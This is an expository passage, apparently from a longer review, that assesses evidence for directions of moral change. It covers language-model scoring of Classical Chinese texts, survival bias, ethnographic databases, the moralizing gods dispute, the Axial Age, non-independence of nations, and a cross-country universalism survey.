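A psychologist would rather put questions to the authors than count their themes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Dead Minds*, adapted a method for approximating this to Classical Chinese. The method, contextualized construct representation, has five steps:

1. Choose a modern questionnaire for the trait of interest, such as individualism.
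2. Replace its statements, which are usually in English, with quotations of similar meaning from old Chinese texts. A program suggests quotations, and the researchers remove the unsuitable ones.
3. Have a language model turn each quotation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Do the same for the passage under study.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity between the passage and each quotation, and average the results.

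The average is the passage's score for that trait. One statement about individualism, for example, is that it is important to voice opinions one's friends don't share. According to Sixth Tone, the method matched it with a passage from the Qing dynasty (1644 to 1912) whose author enjoys having independent views and scorns those who follow others.

A high score shows that a passage resembles the quotations, but a passage can resemble them without agreeing with them. For example, an official who argues at length against harsh punishment uses much of the same vocabulary as one who argues for it.

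To make the language model more sensitive to moral meaning, the team trained it to place paragraphs close together if their titles had similar meanings. The training paragraphs were part of a collection of 21,539 from 667 chapters and articles, with titles such as "filial piety and fraternal duty" and "sense of shame". The best version then assigned 97 percent of 60 questionnaire quotations to the right trait, compared with 77 percent for GPT-4. Ordinary paragraphs were much harder, and the best scores correlated at only 0.30 with a measure based on the paragraphs' titles, slightly better than GPT-4's 0.25. Titles are a crude guide to what a paragraph says, but even so, a score for a single paragraph is clearly very noisy.

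A better test came from the dispute over the New Policies, a set of reforms introduced by the statesman Wang Anshi in the eleventh century that divided the government. Chen and colleagues took an existing dataset of where major officials stood on the reforms and scored those officials' surviving writings for traditionalism and respect for authority. Among 56 officials with a graded measure of support, those with higher scores tended to support the reforms less (correlations of −0.44 for traditionalism and −0.47 for authority). Among 108 officials classified only as opposed, neutral or in favour, the correlations were −0.28 and −0.31.

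This is good evidence that the method detects something real about an author's outlook. However, these men wrote in the same period and language, and some of their texts may discuss the reforms directly. Finding a direction of moral change requires comparing texts written centuries apart, in different genres and with different vocabulary, and the test doesn't show that the scores remain comparable across those differences.

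*Psychological Change and Kinship Intensity in China over Two Millennia* applied the method to more than 7,000 books and 2,000 gazetteers, scoring them for care, loyalty, authority and moral egalitarianism, among others. It found no steady trend, which fits the ups and downs in fiction. It also found a surprising association between strong clans and care. One of the researchers connects this with the Confucian ideal that people should extend the respect and affection they feel for their own family to other families. Moral concern can widen through kinship in this way, whereas the English reader would expect it to widen as family ties loosen.

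### What a Western questionnaire can miss

A questionnaire limits what researchers can find to the topics it covers. *WEIRD Questions* (Atari, Kroupin and colleagues, 2025) argues that psychologists have taken their questions from a small part of human thought and behaviour, mostly the part that interests researchers from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Atari knows the method well, having helped to develop it for Classical Chinese. If the correct performance of ritual lost importance over a thousand years, a questionnaire about individualism and authority might miss the change entirely.

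The conversion into quotations can also introduce errors. One quotation for individualism, about sleeping alone and being unlike the crowd, comes from the song of Tao Ying, a young widow who compares herself to a widowed swan and refuses to remarry. For centuries Chinese moralists praised her as a model of wifely fidelity, a traditional virtue. Out of context the line sounds like a declaration of independence, so a passage praising faithful widows could score higher on individualism because of it. Another quotation, for looseness of social norms, calls freedom of thought the mother of all other freedoms. That is the political language of about 1900, when Chinese writers were absorbing Western ideas, so texts from that time may score as looser partly because they share its vocabulary.

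One remedy would be to score texts against the chapter titles in the team's own collection, such as "utmost loyalty" and "pure and incorruptible", which are categories that Chinese authors and editors chose. Researchers could also score English books against these categories to see which Chinese virtues the English record lacks. Using language models trained from scratch on Classical Chinese, such as *Lüshi-1840* (2026), would at least keep modern opinions out of the scoring.

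Another difficulty is that Chinese authors constantly reused older texts. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) used a language model to search the Twenty-Four Histories, the official histories of China's dynasties, for passages that draw on the *Analects* of Confucius. It found 5,766 matches in works composed between 91 BCE and 1739 CE, and no systematic change over time in how the historians interpreted the passages they cited. The continuity may be real, but a historian who quoted Confucius on duty in 1739 was adding ancient wording to the eighteenth-century record, so methods that score a text's wording will tend to understate moral change.

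### Who wrote the texts that survive

Stefanski points out that old books pass through two rounds of selection. People in the past chose which works to copy, teach and preserve, and modern institutions choose which of the surviving works to digitize. To check the second round, Stefanski repeated the analysis on 5,000 books from four other collections and found the decline again. No one can check the first round this way, because the text of the lost books is not available to analyze.

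Survival bias can create a false trend if the bias changes over time. If copyists in every century preferred war stories to love stories by the same margin, love stories would look too rare throughout, but a rise in their share would still be visible. Suppose instead that the preference changed, while half of all stories were about love in both an earlier and a later century. If 10 percent of the earlier love stories survived and 30 percent of the other earlier stories did, love stories would make up a quarter of the surviving earlier stories. If both kinds of later story survived at the same rate, love stories would make up half of the surviving later ones, so their share would appear to have doubled when it hadn't changed.

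Something similar may have affected Chinese fiction. Catalogues before the twentieth century did not list fiction separately, and Zhong and colleagues warn that the works they found are probably a small, popular fraction of the total. From the fifteenth century, printing houses made growing profits from novels. Later fiction could therefore contain more love because a new public had begun to buy books, or because more of that public's favourite books survived, even if no one's values had changed.

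Most of the writers also belonged to a small elite. Baumard says that the upper classes wrote premodern fiction for themselves, often men writing for men, and that very little survives from anyone else. *Cultural artifacts serve as 'cognitive fossils'* (2023) adds that researchers have validated most of their computational methods on modern material, so the methods may need more work before they support firm conclusions about the past.

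The poems Xue analyzes show how an elite can shape a trend. Favourable references to emperors become rarer over the centuries, which looks like a gradual loss of respect for imperial authority. When Xue leaves out poets who held office, the decline is less stable. Part of the trend may therefore reflect the views of officials, whose feelings about the emperor depended on how he treated them, and neither set of poems records what peasants thought of him.

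Local gazetteers cover many more counties, but degree-holders and officials compiled them, often by copying earlier editions, which makes sudden changes harder to see. Even so, Xue found that gazetteers from counties occupied during the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war from 1850 to 1864, recorded more predation, exploitation and disorder afterwards than those from other counties. A long-run trend would not have predicted this effect of a single war.

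### Arabic, Persian, Indian and Japanese literature

The evidence is thinner for other literary traditions. Baumard and colleagues include fiction from the Arab world, Persia, India and Japan, and Baumard mentions increases in love under the Abbasid caliphs, under the Gupta dynasty in India and in Heian Japan. These findings don't cover fairness, cruelty or the treatment of outsiders. *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction* (Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 65,000 works from over 30 countries and four thousand years, but it measures how far stories depart from reality. Neither study identifies a direction of moral change for any of these civilizations.

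Zhong and colleagues suggest studying Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603 to 1868) next. The government kept the country strictly isolated for most of this period, yet trade, industry and towns grew, and literary historians describe a growing emphasis on romantic love. If friendship and open-mindedness also rose in Japanese fiction while honour and kinship did not decline, Japan would match the incomplete modernization of China in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. If honour and kinship also declined, that would weaken the argument that their later decline in China needed Western influence.

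## What databases of past societies and ethnographies can show

Coded databases cover many societies that left no literature of their own. How researchers code descriptions of these societies determines whether the data can show moral change or only agreement across societies.

### From a description to a code

The Human Relations Area Files (HRAF) stay closest to the original descriptions. The archive holds thousands of complete ethnographies, and anthropologists have indexed each paragraph by subject. Under "Ethics", readers find passages on ideals of virtue, notions of right and wrong, and attitudes to lying or cowardice, but they have to decide for themselves what each passage shows.

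The Ethnographic Atlas, which the anthropologist George Murdock began publishing in 1962, uses numerical codes instead of text to answer fixed questions about more than 1,200 societies, on topics such as marriage, inheritance and slavery. One question is whether people believed in a high god and, if so, whether that god supported human morality. A high god is a creator, so a people who feared that their ancestors' spirits would punish theft could count as having no moralizing god. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023) lists this kind of outdated coding among the biases of such databases, along with missing data and unrepresentative samples.

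Murdock and Douglas White later chose 186 well-described societies for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, spreading them around the world to limit the effects of shared ancestry and borrowing. They tied each society to a particular place and date, and other researchers have added codes ever since. According to results cited in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), loyalty to the local community is at least moderate in 77 of the 83 societies coded for it, and custom prescribes revenge in 48 of 80.

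Seshat: Global History Databank tracks societies over time. Its researchers choose a region, identify the state or other political unit that controlled it in each century, and record whether a given feature of that society, such as a formal legal code, was present, absent, or unknown.

### Why a snapshot can't show a direction

Most ethnographies describe a society at only one date. The anthropologist Raymond Firth, however, lived on the Pacific island of Tikopia in 1928 and 1929 and returned in 1952 to study what had changed.

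Data that record each society at only one date can't show whether the differences between societies are stages of development. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke compared the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that universalist values and trust were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities. Enke also offers tentative evidence that markets caused part of the difference. The comparison doesn't follow any group over time, so a forecaster who concluded from it that moral universalism rises as trade spreads would be assuming that differences between groups reflect stages of development. Hegel's stages of world history rest on the same assumption.

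Sorting the ethnographies by publication date doesn't solve the problem, because a trend in them would partly be another trend in English moral language. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) point out in *Moral universals* that the archive is mostly in English and describes other people's morals from the outside. The sources that Curry and colleagues used appeared between 1704 and 2009. If a missionary in 1850 called a people's marriage customs depraved and an anthropologist in 1970 called them flexible, the customs may have been the same.

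### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

HRAF is better suited to finding out whether people everywhere approve of the same conduct. Curry and colleagues used it to test morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. For instance, two people who want the same field can avoid a fight if both accept that it belongs to whoever held it first, so the theory predicts respect for property. The team used game theory and evolutionary biology to derive seven kinds of behaviour that the theory predicts every society will consider good.

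The researchers sampled 60 societies, each with at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and an ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from these descriptions. Two of them noted whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant, and the three settled their disagreements.

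761 paragraphs yielded 962 moral judgments, of which 961 were positive and one was negative. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk record approval of respecting property.

Alfano and colleagues extended the survey to 256 societies by counting words. They compiled lists of English words and phrases for each value, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fairness, and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs indexed under "Ethics". The earlier readers' judgments allowed them to convert the counts into predictions of whether a value was present. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value. (In the word counts, bravery includes generosity.)

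| Behaviour considered good | 60 societies, human readers | Same 60, word counts | Other 196, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respecting superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

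The word counts overestimate six of the seven values, and fairness by almost four times. Among the paragraphs that human readers had also coded, the method flagged 579 for family values, but the readers found family values in only 110 of those. Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors are similar in both groups of societies, so the true percentages should be similar too. But the other 196 societies scored 7 to 19 points lower on every value, perhaps because less has been written about some of them.

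The method also doesn't distinguish approval from disapproval, since "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. It shows that these subjects come up in accounts of ethics worldwide. The evidence that people approve of these behaviours still comes mainly from the first 60 societies.

That evidence is strong, though the coding rules made agreement easier to find. The rules counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" as approval. English words such as "loyalty" and "bravery" already imply praise, and an ethnographer whose informants disapproved of the same conduct might have written "nepotism" or "recklessness". Alfano and colleagues also found some apparent exceptions. One ethnographer reports that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and that their heroes are healers.

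### Who is owed help, and which duty wins

Every society could approve of cooperation and still undergo a great deal of moral change. If a society approved of all seven behaviours in both 1700 and 2000, every entry in its direction of moral change would be zero, whatever happened in between.

Curry and colleagues found approval of respect for property in 90 percent of their societies, but who could own what varied considerably, and in some societies people could own one another. This coding would not show the abolition of slavery, because a slaveholder who condemned the theft of a neighbour's slave would get the same code as an abolitionist who condemned the theft of a neighbour's horse. A society that demanded blood revenge would also get the same code as one that taught forgiveness, because the coding guide lists both under reciprocity.

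The codes also record little about who is owed these duties. The guide describes respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues quote an account in which the Bedouin took pride in taking an enemy's cattle. The moral circle could expand to include those enemies without any change in the code.

Other changes concern which duty takes priority when two conflict. Curry and colleagues could not measure this, but their impression was that family came before the wider group in some societies and after it in others. They found 18 passages in which the seven values conflicted, and half of these conflicts were between family and group. In a published comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from China. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow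 what is right, even against his father. Both valued devotion to parents, so a code for "helps family" would not record a shift from one position to the other, even though that shift would be a major moral change.

The seven behaviours also leave out most of sexual morality, as the psychologist Paul Bloom points out in another comment. Curry and colleagues reply that cooperation may explain much of sexual morality, but agree that this has not yet been shown. Attitudes to homosexuality and divorce are among those that have changed most in the surveys since 1981, so a list that omits them will make morality look more stable than it is.

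### The dispute over moralizing gods

A thief can disappear among strangers in a city more easily than in a village, where he has to face his victim every day. *Seshat History of the Axial Age* (2019), edited by Daniel Hoyer and Jenny Reddish, suggests that people's shared moral intuitions became less effective as societies grew. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, fear of gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers cooperate and so allowed large societies to develop. If so, moralizing gods should generally appear before societies become very large.

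*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reported the opposite order. It used Seshat data on 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*. The researchers scored each society's complexity from 0 to 1, based on its population, territory, infrastructure, hierarchy and other features. In 12 regions with enough data, they compared the growth of complexity in the seven centuries before and after the first recorded moralizing god.

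Social complexity grew faster before moralizing gods appeared than after. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that such gods appear only after a society has passed about a million people, and that belief in them may help hold empires together but is not needed to build complex societies.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, checked the computer code behind the original paper. Seshat's researchers had marked 490 of the 801 observations on moralizing gods (61 percent) as unknown or suspected unknown. The original analysis treated all of these as absences, which the paper didn't mention.

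The database extremely rarely records moralizing gods as known to be absent. Among the 12 regions, only the middle Yellow River valley in China has such an entry before its first moralizing god. In the other 11, the entries change directly from unknown to present, and the gods never appear before there is writing or a literate observer. In Hawai'i, the database dates moralizing gods to the arrival of Europeans who could write about them, although reconstructions suggest that Hawaiians already believed in spirits that punished wrongdoing.

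Beheim and colleagues then moved the first appearance of the gods one century earlier in every region. This reversed the result, so that complexity grew faster after the gods appeared than before. Suppose, for example, that a region's complexity is 0.2 in the year 300, jumps to 0.6 by 400 and then rises slowly to 0.7. The jump counts as growth before the gods if they first appear in 400, but as growth after them if they first appear in 300.

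The real data contain jumps like this because Seshat gives a conquered region the population of the empire that conquered it. The recorded population of the Deccan in India, for example, went from a few thousand to about 20 million within a century.

A member of the 2019 team replied within days of the critique's release as a preprint. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* objects that the shift mishandles gods who arrived through conquest or contact with societies that were already complex. The objection is fair for six of the 12 regions, where the first recorded gods came with conquerors or missionaries. But when Beheim and colleagues left those six out, they found no clear difference between growth before and after the gods appeared (p = 0.19). They found the reverse order in the remaining regions only when they moved the gods' appearance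 back by 300 years.

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in July 2021. Retraction Watch (2021) reported that their own reanalysis had weakened the conclusions, but according to an update to the reply, two corrected analyses confirm them. The revised paper, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, appeared in another journal in June 2022. It uses an expanded, improved version of the database and maintains that correcting the treatment of missing data doesn't significantly change the main findings. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues explain in *Big Gods and big science* that the new test uses several measures of moralizing supernatural punishment and considers other possible causes of social complexity.

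The published conclusion therefore went from "gods came later" to "gods came first" in the critique, then back to a defence of the original view. The 2019 data do not securely establish either order. Beheim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between missing data and absence in the original analysis, which implies that only about a dozen of the 311 known observations were absences. An analysis that drops the unknowns will find moralizing gods at almost every level of complexity, because nearly all the remaining observations record them as present. The 2022 paper deserves more weight than the 2019 one because the team improved both the data and the statistics.

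### How the spread of writing can look like moral change

The same error can produce a direction of moral change where there was none. When researchers code missing evidence as absence,

observed share = true share × share of societies with evidence

provided that evidence is equally likely to survive whether or not the society had the belief. Suppose that 80 percent of societies believe in punishing gods in every century, but evidence survives for 10 percent of them in the early period and 90 percent in the later one. The observed share rises from 8 to 72 percent. It would look like a religious revolution, although only the record-keeping had changed.

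Leaving out the unknown cases gives the right answer in this example, 80 percent in both periods. But people write about the gods they have and seldom mention the lack of one. If evidence survives only for believers, the share among known cases will be 100 percent in every period, and leaving out the unknown cases would hide any real change.

Text collections have the same weakness. If no one in ProgressGym's thirteenth-century books objects to serfdom, perhaps no one objected, or perhaps the people who did could not write. When poorer people later begin to publish their complaints, a model trained on the record may treat this as a change in values, even if the grievances are old.

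### Was there a single moral turning point?

In 1949, the philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that between 800 and 200 BCE, a period he called the Axial Age, thinkers in China, India, Iran, Israel-Palestine and Greece began to question traditional authority and teach ethics that applied to everyone. He regarded this as the turning point of world history. If these civilizations did move toward the same ethics at about the same time, without copying one another, that would be strong evidence of a shared direction of moral change.

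*A Systematic Assessment of “Axial Age” Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence* (Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues, 2018) used the Seshat database to test the idea of an Axial Age. It coded whether 12 traits that scholars associate with that age were present, century by century, in the five axial regions and in Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan. The traits include moral norms, rulers who are not gods, laws that apply to everyone and limits on a ruler's power.

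Many of the traits appeared hundreds of years before 800 BCE, and some thousands of years before. Egypt and Turkey, which Jaspers had left out, both had strong moral norms by the second millennium BCE. A Mesopotamian liturgy that probably dates from late in that millennium lists moral offences to avoid.

The traits didn't change together either. In Italy, religion became more concerned with morality as Christianity spread, while rule became more autocratic, so the two changes would have opposite signs in a direction that included both. Buddhism was popular in Japan by the sixth century CE, yet the Japanese still regarded their rulers as divine. Cambodia acquired many of the traits in the early first millennium CE, centuries before Buddhism became dominant there. Some regions later lost traits they had gained, and women rarely had equal standing in practice, even under teachings that stressed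 equality.

Mullins and colleagues also coded traits as present or absent, but missing evidence is less of a problem for their main result. It can make a trait seem to appear later than it did, but not earlier, so the finding that many traits are older than the Axial Age still holds. The late date for Cambodia is less certain because little evidence survives about its earlier beliefs.

Some scholars still think something important happened in these centuries. Abrutyn (2021), in *Reconceptualizing the Axial Age as the Re-emergence of Transcendence*, acknowledges the dispute over whether the period was "axial" but considers it undeniable that cultural revolutions shook these societies. Both views can be right, because a yes-or-no code records that a moral norm exists, but not whether a rule for priests has become a rule for everyone. Mullins and colleagues admit that some of their measures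 are crude, and they did find more limits on rulers and more formal law toward the end of the first millennium BCE.

Seshat's researchers have since proposed that a society's size and complexity predict the axial traits better than its date does. According to Seshat Databank's *Featured Publication*, which summarizes the volume by Hoyer and Reddish, these traits emerged repeatedly once societies reached a certain scale and complexity. But large, complex societies also tend to keep more written records, so the spread of writing could again explain some of this pattern.

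## Copying between societies, shared causes and independent change

The axial traits count as repeated developments only if societies developed them independently. Japan received Buddhism from the Asian mainland, so a moral norm that arrived with it is partly a copy, and counting Japan as a separate case overstates the evidence. The problem is greater for the past two centuries, because trade, empire and migration have connected almost all societies.

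### Why 76 countries may amount to three

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, presented to the Royal Anthropological Institute in 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated marriage customs among about 350 peoples and counted how often they occurred together. Among 14 peoples, parents took a name from their child ("father of Mary") and husbands ceremonially avoided their wives' relatives. Chance would have produced about four such cases. Tylor took such overlaps as signs of a general sequence in which societies shifted from the mother's line to the father's as they grew more complex.

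Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that some of these peoples might have borrowed the customs from one another or inherited them from common ancestors. If ten of the 14 descended from a single people that happened to have both customs, Tylor had only five independent cases, hardly more than chance would produce.

The objection applies equally to trends. If acceptance of divorce rises in 20 countries for 20 separate reasons, we learn a good deal about what societies tend to do. If 19 of them followed the first, we learn mostly about influence. Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size:

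effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of countries and r is the correlation between the changes in any two of them. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Accidents in different countries tend to cancel when the changes are unrelated, but correlation makes the accidents repeat, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r.

Jackson and Medvedev had survey data from 76 national cultures. If the average correlation r between pairs of cultures were 0.3, the data would carry as much information as 76 / (1 + 75 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2 independent cases. Adding more countries would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent cases can never exceed 1/r, or about 3.3.

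The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the formula treats every pair of countries as equally connected. If the 76 countries formed eight equal blocs, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each bloc and none between blocs, they would count as about 21 independent cases. Nobody can work out the right figure from the surveys, because a fashion that pushed all 76 countries the same way would look exactly like 76 societies changing in that direction independently.

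Strimling and colleagues' random halves have the same problem. A random split can put neighbours such as France and Belgium in different halves, so the strong correlation between the halves is evidence of a common pattern but not that it arose independently in each country.

Galton's problem hardly matters for some forecasts. If someone uses Spain to predict Portugal, the influence between the two countries helps the prediction. The problem becomes serious when the forecast concerns a society outside the network of influence, or a future in which that network has changed.

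### Corrections and their assumptions

Researchers often analyze nations as if they were independent of each other. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 50 highly cited articles on cultural values and found that only 8 percent tried to correct for this. They then simulated pairs of traits in 236 nations. Neither trait affected the other, but nearby nations resembled each other. When the resemblance was strong, ordinary regression produced a false link in up to 77 percent of the datasets, instead of the expected 5 percent. When the resemblance was between nations with shared ancestry, it produced a false link in up to 36 percent.

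| Correction | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetic model | Places societies on a family tree, usually of languages, and expects close relatives to be alike | Values pass down with the language, with little borrowing |
| Spatial model | Expects nearby societies to be alike | Influence fades with distance |
| Comparison of distant societies | Selects societies far apart in geography and ancestry | The selected societies are effectively unconnected |

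Each of these assumptions fails in some cases. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* points out that phylogenetic methods leave out both borrowing and the effect of local conditions, such as economic development. Spatial models miss ties between countries that are far apart, such as Spain and Peru. Samples of distant societies can still contain related ones. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) notes that the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample includes both the Maori and the Marquesans, and that about half of its variables show traces of shared ancestry or location. But making no correction requires a stronger assumption, that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe.

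In the simulations, a spatial model cut the highest rate of false links from 77 to 23 percent, and a language tree removed the false links that came from shared ancestry. Claessens and colleagues applied both methods to 12 published correlations and found that six became compatible with no association. They retested only the simplest version of each analysis, so their results don't refute the original papers.

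*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns that controlling for non-independence by default may introduce bias as well as remove it. For example, if prosperity makes people more tolerant and also spreads between neighbouring societies, a control for distance would remove part of the real effect. *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, a reply from the team behind the simulations, maintains that the simulated scenarios are plausible and that the usual controls fail in them, whichever alternative works best. Even so, both positions require researchers to state how they think influence spreads.

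Dates provide a further check when the question is about change. A country can't have copied a reform that its neighbour adopted later.

### Three explanations for similar trends

The leading explanations predict much the same history for Western Europe, which became safer, looser in family ties and more connected to the rest of the world. Their predictions differ for other cases.

| Explanation | Proposed mechanism | Prediction that separates it |
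|---|---|---|
| Rising security and education (Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel) | People who can take survival for granted care more about autonomy and tolerance | Values turn back when security collapses, even if foreign ties remain |
| Decline of intensive kinship (Joseph Henrich and others) | People who can't rely on a clan need rules for dealing with strangers | Equally rich populations differ according to their history of family ties |
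| Diffusion (John Meyer and colleagues) | Governments adopt models from empires, treaties and international bodies | Rich and poor countries change at about the same time once they are connected |

The collapse of the Soviet economy was almost a test of the first prediction. Inglehart and Wayne Baker found that several former Soviet countries moved back toward traditional values and a concern with survival in the 1990s, as the theory implies. But official atheism ended along with communism, which could explain a return to religion even if poverty had no effect. These countries were also neighbours with a shared past. In Claessens and colleagues' reanalysis of Inglehart and Baker's data, traditional values in nations 1,000 kilometres apart still had an estimated correlation of 0.96.

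The theory also implies that security comes first and values change later, as a generation that grew up in safety replaces its elders. Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson tested this order in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* (2018) by reconstructing a century of values in many countries and comparing them, decade by decade, with national income. Secularization generally came before economic growth, and tolerance of individual rights predicted later growth even better. In a 2020 study, they found that changes in values predicted later gains in income, secondary schooling and democracy, but that those gains did not predict later changes in values.

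This finding seriously challenges the simple version of modernization theory, but it depends on a large assumption. Nobody surveyed values worldwide in 1930, so the team used the recent answers of people who were young then, assuming that people keep the values of their youth. Critics dispute the same assumption in Welzel's estimates. A third factor that changed values quickly and incomes slowly, such as better government, would also make values change before incomes. The heavy plough comparison suggests the opposite, that prosperity changed culture, though its evidence covers only love stories in medieval Europe.

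Henrich's explanation starts with the medieval Church, which banned marriage between cousins and other relatives and so weakened Europe's clans. In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation by measuring how long populations had lived under the Western Church. Populations with longer exposure were more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. The pattern appeared between countries, between regions of the same European country, and between children of immigrants from different countries who had grown up in the same country. The last two comparisons are the most useful because they hold much of the present-day environment constant.

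These findings don't establish the cause. Communities that were already less attached to their clans may have accepted the Church's rules more readily, and the Church also brought schools, writing and law. *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (Enke, 2017) also supports the link with kinship, using ethnographic records from around the world. Societies with a history of tight kinship relied more on communal values, revenge and shame, while those with looser kinship relied more on universal values and guilt. All of this evidence concerns differences in level between societies. It would explain a trend over time only if values also shift when family ties loosen. The association between strong clans and care in premodern Chinese texts is a reason to doubt that they always shift the same way.

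The best-known evidence for diffusion comes from laws. Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan studied when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. Over the century, international links became a stronger predictor of when a country did so, while domestic politics became a weaker one. By the time most African and Asian colonies became independent, women's suffrage was part of the standard constitution, and a new state could adopt it without wealth or a large suffrage movement.

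However, a country can change its constitution quickly, and people's opinions may not follow. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which they call decoupling. The surveys also show countries diverging worldwide since 1981, which is hard to reconcile with a single global script that should make them more alike. Neighbouring countries have converged, which suggests that people mostly copy those nearby.

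### How people in 60 countries divide $1,000

Most of these studies measure moral universalism indirectly. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured it directly by surveying 63,788 people in 60 countries, which together hold 85 percent of the world's population. Respondents imagined dividing the local equivalent of $1,000 between two people with the same standard of living, keeping nothing themselves. In one set of questions, they divided it between someone close to them (a relative, friend, neighbour, or person of the same religion or ethnicity) and a random stranger from their country, and in another, between a stranger from their country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

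The score is the percentage of the money given to the more distant person, so 50 means equal treatment and 0 means everything goes to the closer one. It doesn't measure generosity, because respondents have to give all the money away. *Moral Boundaries* (Enke 2023) describes universalists as good strangers to meet and people at the other end of the scale as good friends to have.

Averages ranged from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. Differences between countries accounted for only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. Asking people to do what was morally right hardly changed their answers, which suggests that many who favour their own side believe it is right to do so.

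The table shows how a country's average correlates with its other characteristics.

| Characteristic of the country | Correlation | Allowing for income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | −0.24 | – |
| Tight kinship in the past | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Marriage between cousins today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Reliance on irrigation in the past | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |

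In the first row, universalism does not rise with wealth. If anything, people in richer countries were slightly less universalist, and so were richer people within countries. The education result gives even more reason to doubt that patterns found in one culture hold in others. University graduates were more universalist than other people in rich Western countries, as the team had predicted from Western data, but less universalist than other people in low- and middle-income countries. A forecast based on European evidence that universities widen moral concern would have had the wrong sign for most of the world.

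The rows on kinship fit Henrich's account, and so does irrigation, on the theory that farmers who share canals depend heavily on their neighbours. The row on Christianity is harder to interpret. Many of the Christian countries with high scores are in Latin America and Africa, where empires and missionaries brought the religion, so diffusion could produce the same correlation. Ethiopia was never part of the Western Church, but its own Christian tradition forbids marriage even between distant cousins, which would fit an explanation based on kinship. The correlations are adjusted for income but not for ties between countries, so Galton's objection applies to all of them.

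Cappelen and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence on democracy. Comparing age groups within countries, they found that people who had spent more of their lives under democratic government were more universalist. The effect was small, as an increase of one standard deviation in democratic experience went with an increase of 8 percent of a standard deviation in universalism. Among 2,741 migrants, those from more democratic countries treated people within their new country more equally, but did not clearly differ in how they treated foreigners.

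The comparison of age groups also depends on the team's decision to reverse the answers of about 7 percent of respondents, who gave most of the money to the stranger every time and seemed to have answered in reverse. The team had good reason to do this, because these respondents were unusually unlikely to say they had recently helped a stranger. But without the change, the link between universalism and democratic experience is no longer statistically significant.

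Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, object to the instructions used in this kind of survey. An earlier American version told respondents to assume that everyone had the same income. The same income buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States, and the instruction leaves out savings and may lead people to picture a stranger from a country like their own. The global survey mostly avoids these three objections by specifying the same standard of living, but a fourth still applies. A person who lives like an average American would rank near the top of society in Uganda, and respondents may give such a person less because they picture someone privileged.

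Their fifth objection also applies here. A "random stranger" may belong to the respondent's own group. In a country where nearly everyone has the same religion, the stranger is probably a fellow believer too, so an equal split is weak evidence of universalism. This should make uniform countries look more universalist than they are. It can't explain the high score of Nigeria, which is divided between Muslims and Christians. Nor can it explain the low scores of China and India, because a stranger drawn at random from the world would have about a one in six chance of being a compatriot, which should raise their scores. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne propose better wording and leave open whether it would change the results.

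The survey was conducted only once, from September 2020 to February 2021, so it can't show a direction of moral change. Older people were less universalist, with a gap of nearly five points between the ages of 20 and 80, but, as with emancipative values, a difference between age groups doesn't establish a trend. A second round with the same questions would be far more useful for studying trends than adding another 60 countries.

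### The ending of slavery

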